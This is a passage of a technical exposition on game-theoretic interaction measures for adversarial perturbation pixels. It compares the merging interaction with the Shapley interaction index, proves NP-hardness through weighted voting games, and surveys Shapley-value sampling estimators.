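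To measure the interaction within a set S, Wang and colleagues treat S as a single player, whose pixels join a coalition together or not at all. This leaves n − |S| + 1 players. If φ'(S) is the merged player's Shapley value in the new game and φ(i) is pixel i's value in the original game, the merging interaction is

I[S] = φ'(S) − sum of φ(i) over all i in S

Wang and colleagues interpret a positive I[S] as cooperation among the pixels of S and a negative one as conflict. The absolute value |I[S]| is the strength of the interaction, which the algorithm compares with its threshold.

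In the earlier three-pixel example, merging A and B leaves two players. If the merged player joins before C, it raises z from −7 to −4, and if it joins after C, it raises z from −7 to 3. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases, (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5. Separately, A and B have values of 4 and 3, which sum to 7, so their merging interaction is 6.5 − 7 = −0.5.

### The Shapley interaction index

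Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed a different measure in 1999, now called the Shapley interaction index. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, use it to study why some perturbations also fool networks other than the one they were made for. They find that perturbations with larger interactions tend to transfer less well. For two pixels i and j, the index is

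I(i, j) = φ'({i, j}) − φ(i without j) − φ(j without i)

Here φ(i without j) is the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always absent. The merging interaction instead uses φ(i) from the full game, where j joins before i in half of all orders. This value therefore includes part of the two pixels' joint effect, and subtracting it removes that part from the result.

The index can also be written as an average over contexts. Let S be a set of other pixels that are already applied. The joint effect of i and j in this context, beyond their separate effects, is

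Δ(i, j, S) = z(S ∪ {i, j}) − z(S ∪ {i}) − z(S ∪ {j}) + z(S)

To average it, one chooses a size from 0 to n − 2 and then a set S of that size, both uniformly at random. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* gives both forms and describes a positive index as "1+1>2". The index is still used for neural networks. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) splits it by context size, from low-order interactions with few other inputs present to high-order interactions with nearly all of them present.

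For A and C in the three-pixel example, the merged player again has a value of 6.5. Without C, the value of A is 1, and without A, the value of C is 0, so the index is 5.5. The merging interaction subtracts their full values of 4 and 3 instead, which gives −0.5. The three pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Joint dividend | Merging interaction | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
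| A and C | 4 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The merging interaction is the same for all three pairs, even though A and C reinforce each other while A and B overlap. The index, by contrast, ranks the pair A and C far above the other two.

### Two pixels that succeed only together

Suppose a perturbation has only two pixels, A and B, and z rises from 0 to 1 when both are applied but stays at 0 otherwise. Whichever pixel is added second is credited with the full increase, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2. Merged into one player, they have a value of 1, so the merging interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The index instead subtracts each pixel's value when the other is absent, which is 0, so it equals 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

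With only two pixels, the merging interaction is zero in any game. Merging all n pixels leaves a single player worth z(N) − z(∅), and by the efficiency property the individual Shapley values add up to the same number. But the example does not depend on A and B being the only pixels. Adding a third pixel that never changes z leaves the Shapley values of A and B as they were, and their merging interaction is still 0.

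Now suppose that z rises to 1 only when all three pixels are applied. Each pixel then has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging A and B leaves two players, both of which are needed to raise z, so the merged player's value is 1/2. The merging interaction is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. Wang and colleagues would interpret this negative value as conflict between A and B, even though neither pixel can raise z without the other. The index is 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1/2, because each pixel has a value of 0 when the other is absent.

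The same calculation for a few other games shows how much the two measures can differ. In each game, z is 1 if the coalition meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and both measures are for the pair A and B.

| Condition for z = 1 | Merging interaction | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are applied | 0 | 1 |
| all three pixels are applied | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| at least one pixel is applied | −1/6 | −1/2 |
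| at least two pixels are applied | 1/3 | 0 |
| C and at least one of A and B are applied | 1/6 | −1/2 |

A and B complement each other completely in the game where all three pixels are necessary, and are completely redundant in the game where any one pixel is enough. The merging interaction is −1/6 in both games, while the index has opposite signs. In the last row's game, A and B are again redundant because either is enough to make C work, yet their merging interaction is positive.

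### The general rule

Dividends explain these results because Shapley values split each coalition's dividend equally among its members. Let *T* be a coalition with *a* members in *S* and *b* outside it.

- In the original game, the members of S together receive a/(a + b) of T's dividend.
- After the merger, S counts as one player alongside the b outsiders and receives 1/(b + 1).

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, prove both weights. Subtracting one from the other gives the coefficient with which T's dividend enters the merging interaction:

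1/(b + 1) − a/(a + b) = −b(a − 1) / ((b + 1)(a + b))

The coefficient is zero if T lies entirely inside S (b = 0) or has only one member in S (a = 1). A dividend therefore affects I[S] only if its coalition has at least two members in S and at least one outside, and so at least three in total.

If a network's pixels interact only in pairs, every coalition with a nonzero dividend has at most two members, so I[S] is zero for every set S, however strong the interactions are. Kępczyński and Skibski give an example with four players, in which players 1 and 2 together create one unit of a good and players 3 and 4 together create another. Merging 1 with 2 gives the merged player a value of 1, and so does merging 1 with 3. In both cases, this equals the sum of the two players' individual Shapley values, so the merging interaction is 0 for both pairs, even though only players 1 and 2 depend on each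 other. They conclude that merging "fails to distinguish between independent and highly dependent players".

The coefficient is never positive, so a positive dividend either lowers I[S] or leaves it unchanged. I[S] can be positive only if some coalition with pixels both inside and outside S has a negative dividend. In the game where any two of the three pixels are enough, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the three pixels together have a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. The coefficient for a = 2 and b = 1 is −1/6, so the merging interaction is (−1/6) × (−2) = 1/3, as in the table.

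The rule also explains why all three pairs in the running example had the same result. With three pixels, the only coalition that contains both pixels of a pair and a pixel outside it is the coalition of all three. Its dividend is 3, so the result for every pair is 3 × (−1/6) = −0.5.

The index includes T's dividend only if T contains both pixels of the pair, and multiplies it by 1/(b + 1). This coefficient is positive for every such coalition and equals 1 when T is the pair itself. The index for A and C is therefore 4 + 3/2 = 5.5.

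### Small and large contexts

For a pair of pixels, the merging interaction can also be written as an average of the joint effects Δ(i, j, S), which makes it easier to compare with the index. Suppose that s of the other n − 2 pixels are applied. The contribution of the merged pair in this context includes the joint effect once. An individual Shapley value splits the same context into two cases: the partner is absent, with a share of (n − 1 − s)/n, or present, with a share of (s + 1)/n. A pixel's contribution includes the joint effect only if its partner is already present. The two individual values together therefore include it 2(s + 1)/n times, and subtracting them leaves a factor of

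1 − 2(s + 1)/n

The index averages the joint effect of a pair of pixels over all contexts. The merging interaction takes the same average, but first multiplies each joint effect by a factor that depends on how many other pixels are applied. With 64 pixels, the factor is about 0.97 when no other pixel is applied, zero when half of the others are, and about −0.97 when all of them are. The merging interaction therefore measures whether the two pixels reinforce each other more in small contexts than in large ones. If they reinforce each other equally in every context, the positive and negative terms cancel and the result is zero.

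*Proving Common Mechanisms* provides the strongest argument for using the absolute value. It reports a proof that high-order interactions are much larger than low-order ones and account for most of an attack's effect. If most of a pair's joint effect appears when nearly all other pixels are applied, the factor is close to −1 for most of that effect. The merging interaction is then close to the index with the opposite sign, and its absolute value identifies much the same pairs. The sign would have to be interpreted in reverse, because pixels that reinforce each other in the nearly complete perturbation would have a negative I[S]. The proof concerns the increase in a network's classification loss, not the difference between two scores, so it supports the argument only if the score game behaves similarly.

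### What mergers mean in game theory

Game theorists studied the formula in Wang and colleagues' definition for a different purpose well before it was used on adversarial perturbations. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, call the same difference the profitability of a group, which shows whether its members would receive more by acting as one player than by acting separately. Derks and Tijs, in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, had already examined when merging benefits players who receive their Shapley values.

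The glove market described earlier shows why profitability differs from cooperation. The two owners of right gloves compete for the only left glove, and each has a Shapley value of 1/6. If they form a cartel, the owner of the left glove can no longer choose between them, and their total value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. They gain from merging because they are substitutes. The last game in the table above has the same structure, with C as the owner of the left glove.

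Merging can also reduce a group's total payoff when every player is needed. If all n players must take part to earn one dollar, a group of c players receives c/n when its members act separately but only 1/(n − c + 1) when they merge. Flores and colleagues compare this with a unanimous vote, in which every party has equal power regardless of how many seats it holds. Counting three pixels as one player instead of three doesn't change the network's response, so for pixels a loss of this kind reflects how the Shapley value divides the credit rather than a loss of bargaining power.

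Flores and colleagues restate a theorem by Derks and Tijs that a merger does not reduce a group's total if every coalition with a positive dividend either lies wholly inside the group or contains at most one of its members. The coefficient rule gives the same result, because the only other dividends that affect I[S] are zero or negative and have negative coefficients, so they cannot lower it. Flores and colleagues also report a 2003 result by Segal that merging two players is profitable if outsiders always reduce their complementarity (the amount by which each raises the other's contribution) and unprofitable if outsiders always increase it. They note that profitability is therefore not directly related to the pair's own complementarity. Segal's result agrees with the calculation by context, because if the joint effect shrinks as more pixels are applied, the small contexts with positive factors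 outweigh the large ones with negative factors.

### Interaction within larger groups

A component usually has more than two pixels, so a pairwise measure is not enough to define it. Grabisch and Roubens extended their index to larger sets, but for a set of three pixels, the index includes only the dividends of coalitions that contain all three. A group whose pixels interact strongly in pairs could therefore have an index of zero.

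Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, propose a measure that includes the pairs. Their introduction describes interaction as the merged group's value minus the sum of its members' values, the same short formula that Wang and colleagues use. Their formal definition is more specific: each member's value comes from a game in which the rest of the group is always absent. For a group S, this gives

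B[S] = φ'(S) − sum of φ(i without the rest of S) over all i in S

A dividend shared by at least two members of S and b outsiders has the coefficient 1/(b + 1) in this sum, so a dividend shared only by members of S counts in full. In the running example, the three pixels have a merged value of 10 and separate effects of 2, 3 and 0, so B[S] is 10 − (2 + 3 + 0) = 5. The dividends of the three pairs and the whole group add up to the same value, −2 + 4 + 0 + 3 = 5. The merging interaction of the same three pixels is zero.

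Zhang and colleagues state that B[S] equals the sum of the Grabisch–Roubens indices of all subsets of S with at least two members. This is true if each index is computed with the remaining members of S absent. For three pixels that succeed only together, each pair then has an index of 0 and the whole group has an index of 1, so the sum is 1, which equals B[S]. If the third pixel may be present when a pair's index is computed, each pair has an index of 1/2 and the sum is 2.5.

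Positive and negative effects can still cancel in B[S]. If one pair in a group of four has a dividend of 1, the other pair has a dividend of −1, and there are no other joint effects, B[S] is zero. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues divide the group into smaller coalitions in every possible way, again with the rest of the group absent, and take the difference between the largest and smallest total value. In this example, merging only the first pair gives a total interaction of 1 and merging only the second gives −1, so the difference is 2. They apply the measure to language models, with words as players. Because there are too many divisions to enumerate, they estimate the result by sampling and consider only groups of consecutive words.

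### Consequences for finding components

The mismatch follows from the equations in Wang and colleagues' paper. Their text describes φ(i) as the reward when pixel i contributes "independently", which could mean that the rest of S is absent, as Zhang and colleagues define it. But their formula for φ(i) averages over all coalitions of the other pixels, including those that contain members of S. Their pseudocode also computes the values of the existing components before it forms any candidate groups, then subtracts these values from the value of each merged candidate. The program they ran could still have used Zhang and colleagues' definition, so the equations alone do not show which definition produced the published components.

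The choice would make a difference to the algorithm, which considers groups of four neighbouring pixels or components at a time. Suppose that z rises by 1 when four particular pixels are all applied, and that no other combination or pixel has any effect. A candidate group of four may contain some or all of these pixels, with ineffective neighbours making up the rest:

| Effective pixels in the candidate group | Absolute merging interaction | Interaction as defined by Zhang and colleagues |
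|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

When computed exactly, the merging interaction is largest for a group that leaves out one of the four effective pixels and includes a neighbouring pixel that has no effect. The complete group has an interaction of zero, so it falls below any positive threshold. Taking the absolute value makes the negative interactions of incomplete groups positive, but leaves the complete group at zero because its effects have already cancelled. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the interaction grows with each effective pixel added and is largest for the complete group.

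## Whether finding components inherits the hardness

Wang and colleagues argue in a single sentence that finding perturbation components is NP-hard because computing Shapley values is NP-hard. They also assume, without saying so, that components depend on interactions, which are differences between Shapley values. Both premises are true, but they don't imply that finding the components is NP-hard.

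Proving that finding components is at least as hard as computing Shapley values requires showing that a fast method for finding components would also give a fast method for computing Shapley values. The premises establish the reverse, that a fast method for computing Shapley values would help to find components. There could still be a way to find the components without computing any Shapley value.

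### Easy problems with a hard step

Such shortcuts exist for some quantities. Computing the sum of all n Shapley values takes only two runs of the network, even though computing each value on its own is intractable.

A closer parallel comes from voting theory, where the Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by averaging its marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other voters with equal weight. Computing the index is #P-complete in weighted majority games. Yet Rey and Rothe (2013) point out in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that merging two voters never changes their combined index. Half of the coalitions in each voter's average contain the other voter and half do not, so the joint effects cancel when the two averages are added. If the merging interaction used Banzhaf indices instead of Shapley values, it would be zero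 for every pair, and the intractable terms would not need to be computed. When three voters merge, the effects no longer always cancel, and Rey and Rothe prove that deciding whether the merger helps them is intractable.

A whole decomposition problem can be easy in the same way. In *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, Aziz and de Keijzer (2011) note that dividing players into groups with the largest possible total worth is easy in some games where the underlying optimisation problem is NP-hard. In the independent set game, the players are points, some of them joined by lines, and a group is worth the size of its largest subset with no two points joined. Computing that worth is NP-hard in general. But a group is never worth more than its number of members, and a single point is worth 1, so putting each point in its own group gives the largest possible total.

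### A reduction for the interaction index

A valid argument for inherited hardness has to turn a question about Shapley values into one about interactions. This is immediate for the most general form of the Shapley interaction index because, as *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (2024) notes, the index of a group with one member is that member's Shapley value. But a component needs at least two pixels, so the useful case is the index of a pair.

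Wang and colleagues give no reduction for pairs, but one extra player is enough to construct one. Take any game z with n players in which the empty coalition is worth zero, and let i be the player whose Shapley value we want. Add a player d and define a new game: a coalition without d is worth 0, and a coalition with d is worth whatever its other members were worth in the old game. For any set S of the other old players, the joint effect of i and d is then

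z(S ∪ {i}) − 0 − z(S) + 0

The four terms are the worths in the new game of S with both i and d, with i only, with d only and with neither. Together they give i's marginal contribution to S in the old game. The index weights the sets S as the Shapley value does, so the index of i and d in the new game equals φ(i) in the old one.

In the earlier voting game with weights 5, 3, 6 and 1 and a quota of 9, player D had a Shapley value of 1/12. Adding an indispensable fifth player gives the pair of D and that player an index of 1/12 as well. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses a similar construction, a knapsack game in which every coalition without one particular player is worth nothing. It introduces this and other new games because its hardness proofs for SHAP scores did not carry over to Shapley values in general.

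### A reduction for the merging interaction

Adding an indispensable player d does not ensure that every player with a nonzero Shapley value has a nonzero merging interaction with d, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose three players have one vote each and two votes win. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but if d is added and every winning coalition must also include d, the merging interaction of d with any of them is zero.

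Adding n further indispensable players, for a total of 2n + 1, prevents the cancellation. To see why, let every player arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, so that at time p each of the others has arrived with probability p. Let m(p) be i's expected marginal contribution in the old game when each other original player is present with probability p, and let u(p) be the expected worth of those other players without i. A player or merged pair arriving at time p then adds, on average:

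- i and d merged: pⁿ (u(p) + m(p)), because all n further players must already be there
- i alone: pⁿ⁺¹ m(p), because d must be there as well
- d alone: pⁿ (u(p) + p m(p)), because i is there with probability p

Subtracting the last two from the first and averaging over all arrival times gives

I[{i, d}] = ∫₀¹ pⁿ (1 − 2p) m(p) dp

The factor 1 − 2p is positive in the first half of the interval and negative in the second, while pⁿ gives most of the weight to late arrivals. The contexts show that n further players always suffice. The joint effect of i and d can be non-zero only when all n of them are present. If t of the other original players are present too, the context contains n + t players, and the merging interaction multiplies the joint effect by

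1 − 2(n + t + 1)/(2n + 1) = −(2t + 1)/(2n + 1)

This is negative for every t. In a voting game, i never lowers a coalition's worth, so the joint effects are never negative and cannot cancel each other. The merging interaction is therefore zero if i is a dummy player and negative otherwise.

For player D above, m(p) = p²(1 − p), because D changes the result only when A and B are present and C is absent. With n = 4, the integral is −5/504, or about −0.01. If the quota is 11 instead of 9, D is a dummy, so m(p) is zero for every p and the integral is also zero.

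The enlarged game is still a weighted majority game. If the original players have W votes in total and the quota is q, each of the n + 1 new players gets W votes and the quota becomes q + (n + 1)W. A coalition that is missing even one new player has at most (n + 1)W votes and loses, while a coalition with all the new players wins exactly when its original members have at least q votes. In the example, W is 15, so the five new players have 15 votes each and the quota rises from 9 to 84. The numbers are only slightly longer than before, and the network with two ReLU units described earlier can represent the game. Deciding whether two perturbation pixels have a non-zero merging interaction is therefore NP-hard, and so is computing their interaction index.

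### Published results on merging voters

Researchers in voting theory had already proved the hardness of the merging interaction under another name. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a group of voters has a higher Shapley–Shubik index after merging than its members had in total before, which is equivalent to deciding whether I[S] is positive. The proof is by reduction from the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

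Their construction creates a large voter for each number in the list, with 8 times that many votes, and adds three small voters with one vote each. The quota is half of the large voters' total plus 2. Two of the small voters then merge. If the list has no equal split, the large voters in any coalition have at least 4 votes more or less than half of their total, so the three small voters can't affect the result and the interaction is zero. If an equal split exists, the interaction is positive. For the list 1, 1, the weights are 8, 8, 1, 1 and 1, and the quota is 10. The two small voters have a Shapley value of 2/15 each and 1/3 when merged, so their interaction is 1/3 − 4/15 = 1/15.

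Rey and Rothe strengthen the result from NP-hard to PP-complete, even for two voters with one vote each. When the other voters present are one vote short of the quota, either of the two is enough, and the joint effect is −1. When they are two votes short, both are needed, and the joint effect is +1. Rey and Rothe arrange the weights so that all the relevant sets of voters have the same size, below half of the total number of voters, which gives every joint effect the same positive factor. The interaction is then positive exactly if more sets fall two votes short than fall one vote short. Comparing two such counts is PP-complete. So the question is not in NP, meaning that a positive interaction has no short proof that can be checked quickly, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, collapses, which most researchers think unlikely.

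All these results concern exact comparisons. Aziz and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that estimates each index with an error of at most ε. It looks for gains from the reverse operation, splitting one voter into two, and reports one only if the estimate is above 3ε, because the comparison uses three estimated indices. With high probability, every gain it reports is real and it finds every gain above 6ε. For a candidate component of four pixels, the interaction uses five estimates, so the errors can add up to 5ε.

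### From an interaction to a component

The clustering algorithm of Wang and colleagues returns groups of pixels rather than interactions. To prove that finding these groups is hard, we also have to show that the answer to a known hard problem can be worked out from the groups.

Any pixel in the constructed network can represent any voter, so we can place i and d next to each other and surround them with a wide margin of pixels that the network ignores. A candidate group of four neighbouring pixels that contains only one of the two has an interaction of zero, because the ignored pixels have no joint effects with other pixels. A candidate group that contains both has the same interaction as the pair. If the algorithm computes interactions exactly and merges groups with |I[S]| above a fixed threshold γ, its first step therefore puts i and d into one component if and only if the absolute value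 of their interaction exceeds γ.

A non-zero interaction may be far smaller than the threshold γ, but multiplying the network's scores by a large constant raises it above γ. The number of digits in this constant grows only in proportion to n, so the network's description stays short. Whether i and d end up in the same component then shows whether i is a dummy player. The procedure is therefore NP-hard when the interactions are exact and the threshold is fixed. The conclusion of Wang and colleagues holds in this case, although their argument does not prove it.

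### Searching among groupings

Even if every interaction were already known, choosing the best set of components could still be hard. There are 115,975 ways to divide 10 pixels into groups and 51,724,158,235,372 ways to divide 20. Wang and colleagues also allow pixels that belong to no component, which raises the number for 10 pixels to 678,570. Like the number of coalitions, these counts rule out checking every possibility but do not prove that the problem is hard.

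In weighted voting games, evaluating a group is easy, but finding the best division of players into groups can be hard. The best division has the most winning groups. If the votes total twice the quota, finding two winning groups means splitting the votes into equal halves, which is the partition problem again. An algorithm that guaranteed more than half of the maximum would have to find two winning groups whenever they exist, so it would solve that problem. Aziz and de Keijzer prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee half of the maximum, and that none can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

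Correlation clustering is closer to the idea of a perturbation component. Pairs of items are labelled "similar" or "different", and the aim is to find groups that agree with as many labels as possible. For components, the labels would be strong and weak interaction. Some combinations of labels cannot all be satisfied. If pixel A interacts strongly with B and B with C, but A only weakly with C, every grouping of the three violates at least one label. *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (Voice, Polukarov and Jennings, 2014) reports that Bansal, Blum and Chawla proved the problem NP-complete even when every pair has a label.

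A small network can produce any pattern of such labels. If a_i and a_j are 1 when their pixels are applied and 0 otherwise, the unit ReLU(a_i + a_j − 1) outputs 1 only when both are applied. If z is the sum of the outputs of one such unit for every strong pair, the interaction index is 1 for the strong pairs and 0 for all others. Correlation clustering is therefore NP-hard for the score game even if the indices are known. This proof does not work for the merging interaction, which is zero for every group in this network because the pixels interact only in pairs.

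Voice and colleagues study a version in which every group must be connected in a given graph, much as Wang and colleagues merge only neighbours. They prove that it remains NP-complete for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, even if a group's worth is the sum of the weights on the lines inside it. A grid of pixels joined to their horizontal and vertical neighbours is planar, but hardness for planar graphs in general does not imply hardness for grids. They also give an algorithm that, for a long strip of pixels of fixed width, takes time proportional to the strip's length. It requires that pixels that are not neighbours never affect each other's contribution to a group, which may not hold for a deep network.

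None of these theorems applies directly to Wang and colleagues' decomposition, because their definition of a component includes no objective to maximise. "The optimal decomposition" is therefore undefined, and different objectives can give different groupings. In the three-pixel example, the interaction indices were −0.5 for A and B, 5.5 for A and C, and 1.5 for B and C. Maximising the total index within groups puts all three pixels together, for a total of 6.5. If only indices above 2 count as strong, correlation clustering joins A and C and leaves B alone. Maximising the total absolute merging interaction ties the three possible pairs, since the value is −0.5 for every pair and zero for the group of three.

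The clustering procedure avoids most of the search by considering only neighbouring pixels or components. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into blocks of 4 by 4 has 3,136 blocks. There are about 4 trillion ways to choose four of them, but only 3,025 two-by-two squares of neighbouring blocks. Each square is still as hard to evaluate, because its Shapley value as a merged player is an average over all coalitions of the other 3,132 blocks. The hardness proof for the clustering step also still applies when the candidates are restricted to neighbours, because the two decisive pixels in the proof are side by side.

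## Estimating Shapley values by sampling coalitions

A pixel's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the pixels can join, so it can be estimated from a random sample of orders or coalitions. Most of the computation goes into running the network once for each sampled coalition. The number of runs no longer grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but it depends heavily on how small the error must be. Estimating interactions between pixels usually requires much smaller errors than estimating the Shapley values themselves.

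### Averaging over random orders

Castro, Gómez and Tejada described the standard method in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). It is now called permutation sampling, and for the score game it works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the n perturbation pixels, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start from the unperturbed image and switch the pixels on one at a time in that order, running the network after each.
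3. Record each change in z as a sample for the pixel just switched on.
4. Repeat this for m orders and average the m samples of each pixel.

The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over many runs. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average change from pixel i over all orders, so the change in one random order has expectation φ(i), and so does the mean of m such samples.

The estimates also always add up to the total effect of the attack. Within one order, each step starts from the worth where the previous one ended, so the changes sum to z(N) − z(∅). In the three-pixel example, the single order A, B, C gives estimates of 2, 1 and 7. The true values are 4, 3 and 3, and both sets add up to 10. Checking the sum can therefore reveal a programming error but can't measure the sampling error.

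Suppose, as an extreme case, that a perturbation has 3,136 players and z rises by 1 point only when all of them are present. Every player's Shapley value is 1/3,136, but the last player in each sampled order gets the full point. After 100 orders, at least 3,036 players still have an estimate of exactly zero. The estimates sum to exactly 1, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. Checking the sample variance does not reveal it for the players at zero either, because all 100 of each player's samples are identical.

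### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent samples is far from its expected value. If the changes from pixel i lie in a range of width r, the probability that the average of m samples is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²/r²). *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) uses this bound to find the number of samples needed for a single player. With r = 1, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, 738 orders are enough.

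To cover all n players at once, we can add up their failure probabilities. The samples for different players come from the same orders and so depend on one another, but the probability that at least one estimate fails is never greater than this sum. Setting 2n exp(−2mε²/r²) equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives

m = r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

For 64 players and the same tolerances, this is about 1,570 orders. Each order uses 65 images, including the unperturbed and fully perturbed ones, so the total is about 102,000 network evaluations. The 3,136 blocks of a 224 by 224 image require about 2,350 orders and 7.4 million evaluations. This is 49 times as many players but only 50 percent more orders, so most of the additional evaluations come from the greater length of each order.

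For 3,136 players, however, an error of 0.05 has the weakness of absolute errors described earlier. If the whole attack raises z by 1, the average Shapley value is 1/3,136, and the error is 157 times as large. Assigning 1/3,136 to every block, without running the network, would give an estimate within 0.05 of the truth for every block whose value lies between about −0.0497 and 0.0503. If no value is negative, at most 19 blocks can lie outside that range.

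The tolerance therefore has to shrink as the number of players grows. Even if we allow an error as large as the average value, ε = 1/n, the formula gives about 16,000 orders and a million evaluations for 64 players. For 3,136 players it gives 58 million orders and 181 billion evaluations, which would take nearly six years at 1,000 images per second. With this tolerance, the number of evaluations grows roughly as the cube of n.

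Hoeffding's bound is pessimistic because it depends only on the range of the changes, and most changes may be far smaller than the largest. The typical error of an average is its standard error, the standard deviation of the samples divided by the square root of m. In the all-or-nothing game with 3,136 players, the standard deviation is about 1/56, so the standard error falls to the average value after about 3,100 orders, or 10 million evaluations. Reducing it to a tenth of the average value takes a hundred times as many. However, the assumption r = 1 may be too optimistic, because scores before softmax have no fixed limits. Doubling the range quadruples the number of orders the bound requires.

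A practical alternative is to keep sampling until the errors are small compared with the values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) divides the largest standard error by the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, and stops when this ratio falls below a chosen threshold. The allowed error therefore scales with the size of the Shapley values, although the standard errors are themselves estimates.

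### Stratifying by coalition size

A pixel's effect often depends on how many other pixels are already present. In permutation sampling, how often a pixel joins early or late is random. Stratified sampling instead fixes the number of samples for each coalition size, averages the pixel's effect within each size, and then averages those results over all sizes.

In the three-pixel example, pixel A changes z by 2 when it joins first and by 7 when it joins last. When it joins second, it changes z by 0 after B and by 6 after C. The variance of these changes over all orders is about 7.7, of which 4.7 comes from the differences between the averages for the three positions (2, 3 and 7). Stratification removes this part and leaves 3, which comes entirely from the second position. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation* proves that, with the best allocation of samples, stratification never has a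 higher variance than permutation sampling.

The best allocation takes more samples at positions where the changes vary more. For A, one sample is enough for each of the first and last positions, and all further samples should go to the second. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) reports gains from this approach of around 30 percent on average and more than 80 percent at best. The variances are unknown at the start, so *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a two-stage procedure that estimates them from a first round of samples and then allocates a second round accordingly.

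Stratification can also improve the guaranteed error, but only with many samples. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives a bound that is better than Hoeffding's when the number of samples is greater than (n + 1)²/4, where n is the number of players. That threshold is about 1,060 samples for 64 players and 2.5 million for 3,136.

A separately drawn sample takes two network runs, with and without the pixel, and helps to estimate only that pixel's value. A random order provides a sample for each of the n pixels in about n runs. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) instead estimates two averages separately for each coalition size, the worth of coalitions with the pixel and the worth of those without it, so every run contributes to the estimates for all pixels. If the variance within each size stays below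 a fixed limit, the bound on the mean squared error after T runs is proportional to log n/(T − n log n). The corresponding error of permutation sampling is proportional to n/T.

### Pairing each order with its reverse

Another way to reduce the variance is to follow each random order by the same order backwards. The three-pixel example has three such pairs of orders, with these average changes:

| Order and its reverse | A | B | C |
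|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 4.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The variance of a pair's average is 0.5 for all three pixels. With two independent orders it would be 3.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 5 for C, so pairing reduces the variance for A and C but not for B.

Pairing an order with its reverse improves the estimate because it splits the dividend of any two pixels equally, as the Shapley value does. The dividend goes to whichever pixel joins second, and reversing the order gives it to the other. A reversed pair of orders is therefore exact for any perturbation whose pixels interact only in pairs. The remaining error in the example comes from the dividend of 3 that all three pixels share. Averaged over the two orders, the first and last pixels receive 1.5 each and the middle one receives nothing, whereas the Shapley value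 gives each pixel 1.

There is a more general explanation in terms of complements. In the formula for φ(i), the weight of a coalition T that contains i is equal and opposite to the weight of its complement, the set of all pixels outside T. The Shapley value can therefore be written as

φ(i) = sum over all T containing i of  (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n!  ×  ( z(T) − z(N∖T) )

A pixel's Shapley value depends only on the differences in value between complementary coalitions. For A in the example, these differences are −1 for A alone, 3 for A with B, 3 for A with C, and 10 for all three pixels. Weighting them by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 10/3 = 4. Going through an order and its reverse evaluates each coalition along with its complement, which gives these differences directly.

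Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call half of this difference the odd component of the game and prove that the Shapley value depends only on that component. They caution that pairing does not always help, because m evaluations then give only m/2 independent samples.

### Shapley values as a weighted regression

Permutation sampling uses each network run for at most two pixels, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. A regression can use every run for all pixels. It assigns a number x_i to each pixel and predicts that a coalition raises z by the sum of its members' numbers. Among all numbers that add up to z(N) − z(∅), it chooses those that minimise

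sum over all S except ∅ and N of  w(S) × ( sum of x_i over S − z(S) + z(∅) )²

The weight w(S) is 1 divided by the product of the size of S, the number of pixels outside S, and the number of coalitions of the same size as S. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution is exactly the set of Shapley values, whether or not the game is linear.

In the three-pixel example, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/6. The Shapley values are 4, 3 and 3, so the predicted increase in z from A and B together is 7, but the actual increase is 3. The squared errors for the six coalitions add up to 39 before weighting, which is the smallest total possible for three values that sum to 10. The estimates 2, 1 and 7 from the single order A, B, C have a total squared error of 87.

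KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, solves this regression using a random sample of coalitions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over orders for two non-linear decision trees. The regression forces the estimates to have the correct sum, but they are not exactly unbiased. *Improving KernelSHAP* also proposes an unbiased version, which performed worse than the original in that paper's comparison. *Shapley Values* (2025) gives the large-sample distribution of the error, which is approximately normal.

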